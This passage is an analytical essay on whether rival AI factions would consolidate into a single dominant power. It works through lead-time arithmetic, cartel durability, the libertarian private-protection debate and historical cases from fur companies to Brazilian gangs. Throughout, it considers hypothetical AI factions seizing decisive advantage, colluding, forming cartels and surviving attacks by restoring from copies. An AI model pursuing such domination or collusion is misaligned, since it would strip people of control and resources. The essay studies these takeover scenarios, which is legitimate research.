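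He also explains that a project could build such a lead without outpacing the rest of the world combined, by using everyone else's published discoveries and keeping its own secret. Leaks would help the others, but he doubts that spying would speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still made its first bomb four years after the United States.

Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, he writes that he had confused leads measured in ideas with leads measured in time. If a project is 30 ideas ahead and its rivals discover 10 a year, they need three years to catch up. Once they discover 100 a year, they need less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the project would then need a lead of 300 ideas.

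He compares this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. This is the case where projects keep all their discoveries secret. If 90 percent of the leader's ideas come from public research, it is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

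The mistake matters because faster progress shortens both the lead a project needs and the lead it has. Suppose the world discovered 10 important ideas a year during the Industrial Revolution, so a thirty-year lead was 300 ideas. If 300 ideas are still enough for domination, the speed of progress alone doesn't help the leader. It has to discover a large share of the new ideas itself and keep them secret. The table shows how long it would need to build a lead of 300 ideas if nobody stole or rediscovered its ideas.

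| Leader's share of all new ideas | At 10 times the old pace | At 100 times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 years | 30 years |
| 10% | 30 years | 3 years |
| 30% | 10 years | 1 year |

Kokotajlo still thinks it would probably be enough for one corporation to do 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. In this example, that share would be enough at the higher speed but perhaps not at the lower one. He also points out that a small organization can gain control of a large one, so a company might take over a government through lobbying rather than war.

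### How fast capability would have to double

The effect of a lead in time also depends heavily on how quickly an AI system can improve itself. Suppose two factions improve in the same way, but one is six months behind. If capability doubles every *D* months, the leader is always 2^(6/*D*) times as capable as its rival.

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage with a six-month lead |
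|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

For a lead to become overwhelming, capability therefore has to double in much less time than the nearest rival needs to catch up. This may be difficult if every improvement requires a new model. If training took four months and each new model was twice as capable as the last, a six-month lead would make the leader 2.8 times as capable as its rival, however quickly the AI could think of improvements. Building new chips and power stations could take even longer. An AI that could improve without full retraining would avoid part of this delay.

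The table also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. If improvements become harder to find, the leader's advantage shrinks. For example, if capability grows by the same amount each month, a leader that is twice as capable as its rival after one year is only 1.1 times as capable after five. But if the first doubling takes eight months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader's advantage grows from 1.7 times in month 8 to 6.7 times in month 15.

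A leader with a large advantage over each rival may still be weaker than all of them together. If capabilities simply add up, five rivals can together outmatch a leader four times as capable as each of them. Kokotajlo expects coalitions of rivals to have trouble sharing AI research, because much of it depends on a few talented people who talk face to face. AI factions might find this easier, since they could exchange models and data directly, but each would have to trust its allies with the discoveries that kept it safe from them.

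## Whether a market in protection ends in one enforcer

Rivals that don't trust each other enough to share research may still agree to stop competing. Firms that agree to fix prices or divide a market form a cartel, which most governments now forbid. If firms compete mainly because the law makes them, their record is a poor guide to how AI factions with no government above them would behave.

### When cartels were legal

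Many countries allowed cartels for much of the twentieth century, so economists can study what happens without a ban. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews studies of legal and illegal cartels.

| Cartels studied | Legal status | Typical duration in years |
|---|---|---|
| International, 1920–1939 | Legal | 3.7 |
| American export associations, 1918–1965 | Legal | 5.3 |
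| Japanese export cartels, 1967–1972 | Legal, with state support | 10 |
| Prosecuted in the United States, 1950–1969 | Illegal | 7.5 |
| Prosecuted in the United States, 1955–1997 | Illegal | 5.4 |
| International, prosecuted in the 1990s | Illegal | 5.4 |

Legal cartels did not clearly last longer than illegal ones. The comparison is rough, because the samples of illegal cartels include only those that prosecutors caught. The 3.7-year average also leaves out cartels that the Second World War interrupted, and including them raises it to 8.3 years.

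The international cartels of the 1920s and 1930s are probably the closest match to AI factions. Their members generally assumed that their agreements were legal but that no court would enforce them. Some cartels in other samples fell apart within a year, while the De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before it first broke down.

In theory, cheating should be a serious danger to a cartel. Suppose *n* firms share a monopoly's profit equally, and a firm that secretly undercuts the others can take the whole profit for one year before the cartel collapses. The firms will keep the agreement only if next year's profit is worth at least 1 − 1/*n* as much to them as this year's, which is half for two firms and 90 percent for ten. A few patient rivals should therefore find it easiest to collude.

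Levenstein and Suslow find that cartels fail most often because newcomers enter or because members can't agree on new terms when conditions change. Successful cartels limit cheating by monitoring their members, for example through a joint sales agency, and prefer this to punishing cheats with price wars. Members sometimes get better at bargaining with experience, but newcomers become more likely to enter the longer a cartel lasts.

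Competition therefore depends on newcomers as well as a ban on cartels. A cartel of AI factions could keep newcomers out by force, so it might last much longer than most cartels of firms.

Banning cartels can reduce the number of firms. Suppose each firm has fixed costs of 10. If competing firms together earn 40 above their running costs, the industry can support four firms. If a cartel raises those earnings to 100, the industry can support ten, and six will have to close or merge when the government bans the cartel. The ban on cartels helped cause the American merger wave of the 1890s. A government that wants many independent firms therefore has to limit mergers as well. Factions with no government above them could form a cartel or merge, but cartel members can become rivals again more easily than a merged faction can be divided.

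### Nozick's dominant agency

Some libertarian writers have proposed a market with no state above it, in which people buy protection from private agencies. The agencies guard their clients, pursue those who harm them and settle their disputes. Because these agencies are armed and subject to no higher authority, they resemble AI factions more than ordinary firms do.

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that one protection agency or one joint system would come to dominate each area, even if nobody planned it. Suppose a client of one agency accuses a client of another of theft, and the agencies disagree about who is right and fight. Nozick described three ways this could end.

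1. One agency keeps winning. The loser's clients are badly protected against the winner's, so they switch to the winner.
2. Each agency wins near its own headquarters. People who live in the other agency's area move or switch, and each agency ends up with a territory of its own.
3. The agencies are evenly matched. To avoid constant battles, they agree to let a third party judge their disputes. Both survive, but as parts of one legal system.

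The first outcome resembles tipping. A slightly inferior car still works, but a protection agency that is slightly weaker than a rival may lose every dispute between their clients. As its clients leave, the agency has less money to fight with, which gives the remaining clients more reason to leave.

The second outcome depends on how quickly strength fades with distance. Suppose two agencies have headquarters 100 kilometres apart, with strengths of 100 and 80 there. If each loses 1 unit of strength per kilometre, the border will be 60 kilometres from the stronger agency's headquarters. If each loses only 0.1 units per kilometre, the stronger agency wins everywhere, even at the weaker one's headquarters. Distance might protect an AI faction from soldiers, but it would do little against an attack through software.

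The third outcome would produce a singleton only if the joint court had enough force to overrule the agencies. Otherwise, the agencies could go back to fighting.

According to *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy* (Powell and Stringham 2009), Nozick also argued that the dominant agency could legitimately outlaw risky competitors if it compensated them with protection, and that it would then become a minimal state. His prediction that one agency would dominate doesn't depend on whether it has a moral right to outlaw competitors.

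### Cowen's network of protectors

The economist Tyler Cowen reached a similar conclusion without assuming that the agencies fight first. His *Law as a Public Good* (1992) argued that protection is a network industry, in which firms have to cooperate with their competitors to do business at all. Caplan's *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (1993) illustrates the idea with credit cards. A supermarket needs nothing from other supermarkets, but a bank that issues Visa cards needs Visa's central computer and general acceptance of Visa cards.

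Protection agencies would need each other in a similar way. A price war between supermarkets doesn't bother their shoppers, but an agency's clients would object if other agencies ignored its decisions. The agencies would therefore join a network with agreed procedures for settling disputes.

Cowen thought the network that protection agencies use to settle disputes would also let them collude. Cartels usually have trouble with members who cheat and newcomers who charge less, but the network could expel the cheats and refuse to deal with the newcomers, leaving both unable to promise clients that disputes would be settled peacefully. The remaining members could divide the market into territories and start collecting taxes, and nobody outside could stop them because they would hold nearly all the weapons.

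The economist David Friedman described a market for law in *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973) and defended the idea in *Law as a Private Good* (1994). By Cowen's account, Friedman thought that agencies that settled their conflicts by violence would lose customers through ordinary competition, so the other agencies wouldn't need to use force against them. He also expected a very large number of agencies, which would make collusion difficult. And he thought such a society would be safer from a seizure of power than one with a government, because businessmen were less hungry for power than officials.

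Cowen answered in his *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy* that an outlaw agency might attract clients by promising never to hand over guilty customers for trial. Other agencies would have to threaten it with force or cut off relations with it, and they could use the same methods against an agency that merely charged lower prices. Cowen argued that if there were too many agencies to organize a cartel, there would also be too many to punish outlaws.

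Cowen also denied that having many agencies would show that power was divided. Many police forces and local governments already exist, but they work together. He thought the number of independent sources of final decisions mattered more. By this standard, a thousand AI factions that had to obey one arbitration system would be a singleton, even if each owned its own computers and the HHI was only 10.

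### Agreements that enforce themselves

*Networks, law, and the paradox of cooperation* (Caplan and Stringham, 2003) replies that Cowen overlooks the difference between agreements that are self-enforcing and those that are not. An agreement is self-enforcing if each party does best by keeping it as long as the others do. A shared format for cheques is self-enforcing, since a bank gains nothing by using a format that no other bank can read. Price-fixing is not, because each member of a cartel would profit by secretly charging less.

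Caplan had already drawn this distinction for boycotts. An agency has its own reason to avoid outlaws, because they might kill its employees. But if it refuses a profitable deal with a cheap newcomer, it loses the profit while the whole industry benefits. Agencies might therefore succeed in shunning outlaws but fail to keep out competitors.

Caplan and Stringham support this with evidence from networks of firms. Visa and MasterCard each have thousands of member firms that still compete vigorously with one another, as do the two networks. Before the United States had antitrust laws, its banks set up clearinghouses, associations that settled payments among members. A clearinghouse inspected its members' finances and could fine or expel those that broke its rules, but members could also leave. The Suffolk Bank of Boston ran a network that some banks found too restrictive, and many of them moved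 to a rival when it opened in 1858.

This evidence has limits. Caplan conceded that competition within Visa might be due to antitrust law. That objection doesn't apply to the clearinghouses, but banks that left the Suffolk system still had courts and police to protect them. Caplan and Stringham conclude that collusion is no more common or successful in network industries than elsewhere, but say a full comparison was beyond their paper's scope.

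In *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, Cowen and Sutter (2005) accept that price-fixing is harder to organize than arbitration, but argue that arbitration also requires a lot of organization. An arbitration network has to choose judges, agree on rules, admit members and expel those that ignore its decisions. It could then keep newcomers out by refusing to arbitrate with them.

Suppose a newcomer earns 1,000 a year from its clients, before the cost of settling disputes, and has 20 disputes a year with established agencies. If each dispute costs it 5 to arbitrate or 60 to fight, it pays 100 a year with arbitration and 1,200 without it, which is more than it earns. The network can therefore ruin the newcomer by refusing to arbitrate, even if its members don't agree on any prices.

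The members also lose by fighting, so some might prefer to make private deals with the newcomer. Whether they do depends on how much they would lose if they were expelled. Suppose there are 20 equal agencies, and each loses 1 a year for every other agency it can't arbitrate with.

| Agencies in the network | Agencies outside it | A member's loss if it joins the boycott | A member's loss if it changes sides |
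|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| 15 | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| 11 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Each member obeys the network as long as the network contains a majority of the agencies. Once half the agencies have joined a rival network, the rest do better by leaving too, much as banks left the Suffolk system. But no member wants to leave first unless it expects many others to follow.

Boycotting a newcomer is therefore now in the members' own interest. In comments on Caplan's outline, Levy (1993) pointed out that Caplan's distinction between boycotts assumes more than one network. A defender of Cowen's conclusion would have to show that a single network is likely to form before its rivals do, and that it would expel members even though this hurts those that stay. Cowen's critics would have to show either that several networks can coexist or that agencies can settle disputes in pairs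 without any network.

Caplan expected agencies to deal mostly in pairs. Most crime is local, so an agency in Los Angeles would rarely have a dispute with one in Boston. He also thought that with six to twenty roughly equal agencies, repeated dealings would be enough to keep the peace. Cowen conceded a related point about countries in his 1992 article, writing that a world government would help relatively little in dealing with Americans who murder Canadians. AI factions might have far more contact if they all used the same networks, satellites and chip suppliers, and a common system for settling disputes would then be more useful to them.

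Cowen and Sutter give two examples of networks that began with a useful task and later restricted competition. Medieval merchant guilds organized boycotts of cities whose rulers seized merchants' goods, and often later restricted entry to benefit their members. American colleges formed the National Collegiate Athletic Association in the early 1900s to limit violence in football. It later capped what colleges could give their athletes, and in 1952 it approved measures to punish members that paid players. A rival association failed to stop these restrictions.

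Work on industries unrelated to protection also supports Cowen's mechanism. In *Not from Concentrate*, Barry, Hatfield and colleagues (2023) argue that firms that depend on collaboration with their rivals can use this dependence to collude, and that dividing the industry among more firms doesn't prevent it. A low HHI would therefore be a weak safeguard if AI factions needed each other's cooperation.

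Cowen and Sutter's strongest evidence is that governments exist all around the world, which counts against the idea that competing agencies could share a territory for long. But there are nearly 200 governments and none rules the world, so history also gives reason to doubt that consolidation leads to a singleton.

### Rulers who compete for territory

Cowen and his critics both assume that people choose who protects them. Skaperdas (2011), in *Proprietary Public Finance*, doubts that they could choose. A business can hire guards from a company like Brinks without much fear of extortion, because it could sue. Without courts, nothing except social norms stops the guards from taking more than bandits would.

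In Skaperdas's model, rulers tax the producers in their territory and fight each other for more territory. Everyone else chooses to be a producer, bandit, guard or soldier, whichever pays best. Guards protect producers from bandits, and soldiers win territory from other rulers. The table applies his formulas to 100 people, with *m*, the decisiveness of fighting, equal to 1.

| Arrangement | Producers | Bandits | Guards | Soldiers | Output |
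|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No organized protection | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| One ruler | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Two rulers | 57 | 0 | 14 | 29 | 29 |
| Four rulers | 50 | 0 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 25 |

In Skaperdas's model, each producer spends half their time guarding what they make, so output is half the number of producers. A single ruler raises output from 25 to 40 by getting rid of bandits but keeps the whole gain of 15. That profit attracts competitors, and if entry is free, the number of rulers rises to four and they spend the entire gain on soldiers. Skaperdas finds competition among rulers the most stable arrangement he considers, although it produces no more than having no protection.

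Higher decisiveness leaves fewer rulers, because each has to hire more soldiers. When *m* is 7/8, seven can survive instead of four. A high cost of entry also reduces the number, and if even two rulers can't recover that cost, one remains. The cost of the chips and power stations a new AI faction would need could have this effect. Skaperdas considers only values of *m* up to 1, so his model doesn't cover the case in which Hirshleifer expects anarchy to break down.

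In this example, the producers are no better off with one ruler than with four, because the ruler takes everything beyond what they could have kept for themselves. If the ruler is better than bandits at extracting income, each producer's income falls from 0.25 to about 0.15. Consolidation among AI factions could similarly end an arms race without giving people any of the resources this frees, and could even leave them worse off than before.

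The rulers would also gain if they could commit to fighting less. Skaperdas describes how the leading clans of medieval Genoa, after decades of fighting, hired an outside official called a podestà. A new podestà came each year and did basic police and administrative work, but his powers were too limited for him to join one clan against the others. The arrangement seems to have worked for several decades.

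Skaperdas represents commitment as the fraction of the territory that rulers divide equally, regardless of the size of their armies. If four rulers divide 80 percent of it this way, his formulas imply that about 11 people in 100 become soldiers instead of 37.5, and output rises from 25 to 36. Several rulers who can make credible promises may therefore produce almost as much as a single ruler would, which weakens the argument that rivals must merge to stop wasting resources on arms.

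### A central power that only prevents collusion

Robin Hanson, who expects the AI market to split among many firms, took a middle position in the debate over private law. In *Law as a Regulated Private Good* (2000), he agreed with Friedman that outlaw agencies would probably lose customers even without much coordination by the others. He also thought Caplan might be right that the network effects were weak. But he agreed with Cowen that collusion was a serious concern, because even a small chance of tyranny would put most people off private law.

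Hanson therefore proposed that private agencies make and enforce law, while a central government prevents them from colluding and defends the country. He gave both jobs to one body because an army that can repel an invasion can also help defeat a coalition of agencies. One objection is that such a government would not keep to these two jobs. Hanson thought it might, if the public regarded them as its only legitimate functions.

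To regulate AI factions, this central power would need a great deal of force. Suppose there are ten factions, each with one unit of fighting effort, and six of them unite against the central power. If *m* is 1, the central power needs 54 units, or 84 percent of all the force in the world, to have a 90 percent chance of winning. If *m* is 2, it needs 18 units, or 64 percent.

A regulator this strong would probably be a singleton. Hanson's proposal could preserve competition among AI systems, as antitrust does among firms, but only with a single power above them. If that power no longer depended on people for taxes, soldiers or votes, public opinion would be a weak restraint on it.

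### If AI systems can verify commitments

Participants in this debate assumed that people would run the agencies. AI factions might be able to inspect one another's software or build a joint system to enforce a deal, as in Dai's proposal for mergers. These abilities would affect some of the debate's premises more than others.

Better verification would weaken Caplan and Stringham's distinction between a cartel and a shared standard, which would help Cowen's side on this point. If a faction could prove that it would refuse to deal with a newcomer, it would no longer be tempted to cheat on the boycott, or at least could not cheat secretly. A cartel could then be as reliable as a shared standard.

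Preventing cheating would not remove every cause of a cartel's failure. Suppose cartels face the same risk of collapse every year and last five years on average, and cheating causes a fifth of collapses. Eliminating cheating would then raise the average only to 6.25 years. The factions would still have to agree on new terms when their strengths changed, unless they had already bound themselves to a rule for setting those terms.

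Better verification could also help keep the factions independent. If two factions can check a treaty between themselves, they don't need a network to settle their disputes, and no network can threaten to expel them. A faction could also commit to arbitrate with any newcomer. But checking every pair takes more work as the number of factions grows. Five factions form 10 pairs and 20 form 190, so a large group would have more reason to set up one common inspector. If the factions gave that inspector enough force to punish violations, they would have produced Nozick's third outcome.

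The ability to switch protectors carries over less easily to AI systems. In Nozick's first outcome, a winning agency grows because the loser's clients join it. Copies of an AI system that share their faction's aims would not switch sides, so the winner would have to capture the loser's computers or persuade the whole faction to merge. Human allies might still switch, so a faction that relied on them for territory or labour could lose that support after a few defeats, even if all its copies stayed loyal.

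## What happened when firms and gangs fought their rivals

The debate over private protection drew mainly on theory and on peaceful firms such as banks. In a few markets, though, rivals have fought each other with weapons. These rivals were either trading companies far from the nearest court or criminal gangs that couldn't take a dispute to court. Some of these markets ended with one dominant organization, and others kept several.

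Brazil's ban on the mahogany trade caused a spike in violence in the Amazon, according to research by Chimeli and Soares cited in *Pax Monopolista and Crime* (Biderman, De Mello and colleagues, 2018), a study of a São Paulo gang. The wood was the same as before, but traders could no longer legally enforce contracts. Violence may have replaced the courts as a way to collect debts, or it may have become an easier way to take business from competitors.

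### Two fur companies at war

Among lawful businesses, the closest parallel to a contest between AI factions is the North American fur trade. The Hudson's Bay Company had held an English royal charter since 1670 and shipped its goods through Hudson Bay. The North West Company was a partnership between Montreal merchants and traders who spent the winter in the interior. Both bought pelts from Indigenous hunters in what is now western Canada.

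The North West Company had already absorbed two rivals. The Dictionary of Canadian Biography's *McGillivray, William*, its entry on the company's leader from 1804, describes how the company merged with a smaller competitor in 1787, soon after one of that competitor's partners was murdered. A five-year struggle with another Montreal firm, the XY Company, ended in 1804, when the North West Company gave it a quarter of its shares.

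That left two large rivals. The Hudson's Bay Company could import goods more cheaply through the bay and refused to let the North West Company use the route. By 1806, the North West Company had spent more than £45,000 on expeditions to establish itself on the bay. It also tried several times to buy control of its rival. Edward Ellice, a London merchant with interests in the Canadian trade, offered £103,000 for Hudson's Bay shares in 1804, without success, according to his entry in the Dictionary of Canadian Biography. According to a history on Electric Scotland, one partner then wanted to buy a controlling interest, while McGillivray's brother Simon thought it would be easier to fight or to divide the territory.

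Serious violence followed the Hudson's Bay Company's decision in 1811 to give one of its shareholders, Lord Selkirk, land for a farming colony on the Red River, near present-day Winnipeg. The colony threatened the North West Company's route to its richest fur district and lay in the region that supplied pemmican, the dried buffalo meat that fed the company's canoe crews. Early in 1814, the colony's governor banned the export of food, and his men seized hundreds of bags of pemmican. The two sides reached a short-lived compromise that summer.

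On 19 June 1816, Métis fighters allied with the North West Company killed the new governor, Robert Semple, and some 20 settlers at Seven Oaks. Two months later, Selkirk arrived at Fort William, the North West Company's main inland depot, with a few regular soldiers and 90 mercenaries. He arrested William McGillivray and several partners and seized the fort and their furs. *The North American Fur Trade* (Carlos and Hoffman, 1986) reports that the company lost two years' trade as a result.

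Even then, the winner couldn't take everything. McGillivray got bail in Montreal and asked the colonial governor to order the fort's return. Both companies were also running out of money. The Hudson's Bay Company owed the Bank of England about £100,000, and the North West Company had lost its richest partners and replaced many of them with McGillivray's relatives. OpenTextBC's *The New HBC and the New Nation to 1860* adds that disease, famine and fighting over scarce resources brought the trade close to collapse after 1818.

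### How the merger came about

Simon McGillivray opened the final negotiations in December 1820 and concluded them within three months, with Ellice's help, according to a letter of his quoted in the Dictionary of Canadian Biography's *McGillivray, Simon*. The companies merged on 26 March 1821 under the Hudson's Bay name. McGillivray put the agreement to the North West Company's partners that July, and they accepted it within three days.

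The British government wanted the merger, but accounts differ on how much the government contributed to it. A biography of Ellice on History Home says that the colonial secretary, Lord Bathurst, consulted Ellice in 1820 about combining the companies, and it credits Ellice with bringing the merger about. Simon McGillivray gave himself the leading role. The McCord Museum's *Act*, a catalogue entry for the law that Parliament passed on 2 July, describes the law's purpose as clarifying the rules for the trade after the fighting. The law let the Crown give the merged company an exclusive licence, which made peace more valuable to both sides. Two AI factions would have no such outside authority to reward them for merging.

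William McGillivray insisted that the companies had "negotiated on equal terms". His biography says this equality was only apparent, and his family's firms went bankrupt in 1825. A weaker AI faction would also risk being equal in name only if its influence after a merger depended on continued bargaining rather than on aims built into the merged system.

The merger had mixed results for the hunters. *The Hudson's Bay Company's Monopoly (1821-1850)* says that it reduced violence, intimidation and the use of alcohol as a trade good. But hunters had few other places to trade, and some historians think they paid too much for goods. Carlos and Lewis, in their history of the trade, write that the Hudson's Bay Company was a monopsony, or sole buyer, until trappers to the south began to compete seriously in the late 1840s. In 1858, John Roebuck told the British Parliament that the companies had "cheated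 the public" by uniting, according to Hansard, its record of debates.

### Why a profitable agreement took 17 years

The companies had held earlier talks in 1804–06, 1811 and 1815. The holdout problem that Kamien and Zang describe doesn't arise with only two firms, so something else must have prevented a merger. Carlos and Hoffman examined letters between the companies, and between the Hudson's Bay Company and its London committee. They identify four obstacles: incomplete information, commitment to strategies that made talks break down, how the law defined each side's rights, and changes in the environment.

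Incomplete information can block a merger, much as it can block peace between states in Fearon's account. Suppose a merger is worth 100 more to two companies together than continued fighting. The first company makes an offer without knowing whether the second is weak and would accept 20, or strong and would demand 70. It thinks these are equally likely. An offer of 70 always succeeds and leaves the first company with 30. An offer of 20 leaves it with 80 but succeeds only half the time, for an average of 40. It therefore offers 20, and half the time the fighting continues. It could raise its offer after a refusal, but a weak company that expected this would refuse the first offer too.

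The companies' actions could also undercut what they said in negotiations. In 1815, the Hudson's Bay Company was discussing an arrangement to leave the Athabasca district to its rival, but it had already sent an expedition there. After that December's talks failed, the companies turned to physical threats, using hired bullies and kidnapping.

Disputed legal rights also made agreement harder. The Hudson's Bay Company claimed exclusive trading rights over an enormous area under its charter, and the North West Company disputed the charter's validity. A company that expected the courts or Parliament to support its claim had less reason to compromise. AI factions with no government above them wouldn't face this obstacle.

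Meanwhile, competition was depleting the animals that both companies wanted. Carlos and Hoffman conclude that the companies bargained for so long that this depletion destroyed much of what they could have gained by merging. In the standard population model that Carlos and Lewis use for beavers, the sustainable catch is largest when the population is half the maximum the land can support. If overhunting cuts the population to half of that level, the sustainable catch falls by a quarter. Halving the population again cuts the catch to 44 percent of its peak. Neither company could prevent this alone, because its rival could take any animals it spared. AI factions might similarly use up or wreck what they were bargaining over, especially if they fought over chip factories that take years to rebuild.

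### Dutch companies with a common enemy

The Dutch companies that traded with Asia in the 1590s united sooner. Merchants from several cities had set up separate companies, which bid up the price of spices in Asia and drove it down at home. The companies weren't at war with each other, but the Dutch Republic was at war with Spain, whose king also ruled Portugal, and the Portuguese had forts and warships along the Asian trade routes.

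In March 1602, the Dutch government merged the companies into the Dutch East India Company, or VOC. It gave the VOC a 21-year monopoly on Dutch trade with Asia and the right to build forts, raise soldiers and make treaties. The companies had two reasons to unite: a common enemy, and a government that could grant and enforce a monopoly. A third, stronger AI faction might give two others a common enemy, but not such a government.

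### One gang in São Paulo, several in Rio de Janeiro

Criminal gangs can't use courts to enforce a merger, but a single gang can still come to dominate. The Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC, or First Capital Command) began in the prisons of São Paulo. Lessing (2018) describes it as probably the most powerful prison gang in the world. *From dispersed to monopolized violence* (Dias and Darke, 2016) traces its rise to dominance in the prisons over about twenty years. By the early 2000s, the PCC also controlled the city's wholesale drug supply.

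The PCC's control of prisons gave it power outside them. Criminals expect to spend time in prison, where the PCC can protect or punish them, so they have a reason to obey it while they are free. Members pay a fixed monthly fee but stop paying if the police arrest them. The PCC forbids killing without its permission and runs tribunals to settle disputes.

The PCC leaves street sales to local dealers, many of whom work in favelas, poor settlements with little state presence. According to Biderman and colleagues, each dealer has to buy a fixed amount of drugs from the PCC and can keep the profit from selling more, so the PCC doesn't need to monitor dealers' earnings. It profits from its monopoly by lowering the quality of the drugs rather than raising the price, which makes it hard for a competitor to undercut.

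When Biderman and colleagues wrote, three large gangs divided the Rio de Janeiro metropolitan area and often fought over territory. Corrupt police sold the gangs protection and retaliated against those that didn't pay. Like the PCC, these gangs had started in prison, so a prison origin alone doesn't explain the PCC's monopoly.

An attacker can win more in Rio than in São Paulo. Each gang in Rio runs both wholesale and retail sales in its territory, so whoever captures a favela gets the whole business. In São Paulo, an attacker would have to take over street dealers one at a time and would still face the PCC in prison. Suppose an attack costs 20 and has an even chance of success. The attacker can expect to gain 30 if the prize is a business worth 100, but to lose 15 if it is a single dealer's trade worth 10.

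A challenger would need to defeat the PCC inside the prisons and outnumber it in each one. The police also guard the prisons at public expense. An AI faction might have a comparable advantage if it controlled something that all the others needed and none could easily attack. It could then set the rules for many smaller factions without eliminating them.

### Whether monopoly brought peace

Biderman and colleagues use the name "Pax Monopolista" for the idea that one dominant criminal organization reduces violence. In theory, the effect depends on how easily newcomers can enter. A monopolist that nobody can challenge has little need to fight, but one that faces repeated challenges may be more violent than several competing gangs.

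To test the idea, they studied 510 favelas that the PCC entered between February 2005 and September 2009. They dated its arrival from calls to an anonymous crime hotline that mentioned the gang by name. They then compared how crime changed in favelas the PCC had entered with how it changed in those it hadn't yet reached, a method known as difference-in-differences.

The favelas averaged 0.935 reported violent crimes a month in 2005. The table shows how the estimated effect of the PCC's arrival changed as the researchers allowed for more differences.

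| What the estimate allows for | Change in violent crimes per favela per month |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.131 |
| Lasting differences between favelas | −0.126 |
| Also a general trend over time | −0.083 |
| Also a separate trend for more violent favelas | −0.102 |
| Also changes in property crime | −0.099 |
| Also violent crime in the previous six months | −0.082 |

The first figure is positive because the PCC entered the more violent favelas earlier. The main estimate, −0.099, corresponds to a fall of about 11 percent. The PCC's arrival had no clear effect on property crime. The estimated fall in homicide alone was about 16 percent, but there were too few killings in these favelas to distinguish that from no effect.

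The hotline is an imperfect way to date the gang's arrival. In May 2006, the PCC attacked the police and other security forces across São Paulo, and more than 150 people died in the attacks and the police retaliation. In less than two months, the share of the 510 favelas with a recorded PCC presence rose from 46 to 74 percent. Some callers may have started to mention the gang only because it was in the news. So many of the recorded arrivals fall in those two months that their effect is hard to separate from other changes in the city at the time. Victims might also have stopped reporting crimes to the police, but surveys found no general fall in reporting in favelas.

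The study can't explain most of the fall in São Paulo's homicide rate, which dropped from almost 50 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 10 in 2013. The 510 favelas had only 12 percent of the city's violent crime, so an 11 percent fall there would reduce the city's total by about 1.3 percent. The PCC may also have reduced violence outside these favelas or before 2005, but homicide was already falling before the gang spread through the favelas. Other explanations include more imprisonment, gun control, better policing and a smaller share of young men in the population. Crack cocaine had helped drive up violence in the 1990s, so the PCC's decision not to sell it may also have reduced homicide.

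Pantaleão uses data on jobs, new firms and the brightness of lights at night to argue that the PCC's dominance also helped the economy. But fighting over territory can also fall without a dominant gang. In Rio, crime fell in favelas after state police occupied them. Biderman and colleagues note that crime may have fallen because the police enforced the law or because their presence stopped gangs from fighting over the favelas.

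### American gangs and the business of protection

Monopolies in protection also differ in how much violence they need. In Los Angeles, a prison gang called the Mexican Mafia has power over many small street gangs because it controls protection in the jails. Unlike the PCC, it doesn't supply drugs, so it taxes drug sales and has to punish gangs that don't pay. Biderman and colleagues guess that this market structure leads to more violence than São Paulo's and less than Rio's, but they have no data to compare the cities.

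The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1971 that the main business of organized crime was extorting people in illegal trades, rather than running those trades. Extortion lends itself to monopoly if the victims can't protect themselves, hide or move away, if the gang can monitor what they earn, and if each victim knows that the others get the same treatment.

These conditions don't always produce one organization. Five Mafia families have operated in New York since 1931, and they set up a joint council, the Commission, to settle disputes. In Chicago, whose Prohibition-era gang wars are among Hirshleifer's examples of anarchy, one Mafia organization, the Outfit, came to dominate. Both cities had a large illegal alcohol trade under the same federal ban, so Prohibition can't explain the difference by itself. New York's size may have made it harder for one family to control, and the Commission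 gave the families an alternative to war. But two cities are too few to separate these causes from chance.

### Crackdowns and splits in Mexico

Outside pressure helped unite the fur companies, but it can also break organizations apart. Under President Felipe Calderón (2006–2012), Mexico's government confronted drug cartels directly. Dell (2015), whose results Biderman and colleagues summarize, found that violence increased after Calderón's party won local elections, but only where a rival cartel controlled the drug traffic nearby. Rivals were probably trying to take over from cartels that the crackdown had weakened.

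Arresting or killing a cartel's leaders may also start a fight within the cartel over who takes over, according to work by Ríos (2013) that Biderman and colleagues cite. The cartel may then split, as Arturo Beltrán Leyva's did after Mexican marines killed him in 2009. A split like this lowers the HHI, though violence may rise.

An AI faction might not have this weakness. If its leader were a program, the faction could restore it from a saved copy, and subordinates with the same aims would have no reason to fight over the succession. Destroying part of such a faction would make it smaller without creating new rivals.

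Scarcity can also provoke fighting. Castillo and colleagues (2014) found that homicides in Mexico increased when less cocaine arrived from Colombia, but only in places with more than one cartel. If the supply falls by 10 percent and the price rises by 30 percent, total revenue rises by 17 percent, so there is more to fight over. A temporary shortage of advanced chips could have the same effect on AI factions if each remaining chip became much more valuable.

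### What separates these outcomes

| Case | Main rivals | What they competed for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur trade, 1811–1821 | Two companies | Pelts, routes and food | One company, through a merger |
| Dutch trade with Asia, to 1602 | Several companies | Spices, against a foreign enemy | One company, through a union that the government arranged |
| São Paulo | Many small gangs | Places to sell drugs | One gang dominates, with many independent dealers |
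| Rio de Janeiro | Three large gangs | Favelas and all the drug sales in them | Several gangs, with frequent wars |
| New York | Five families | Extortion and illegal trades | Several families, with a joint council |
| Chicago | Several gangs | Illegal alcohol and other trades | One dominant organization |
| Mexico | Several cartels | Drug routes | Several cartels, some of which split |

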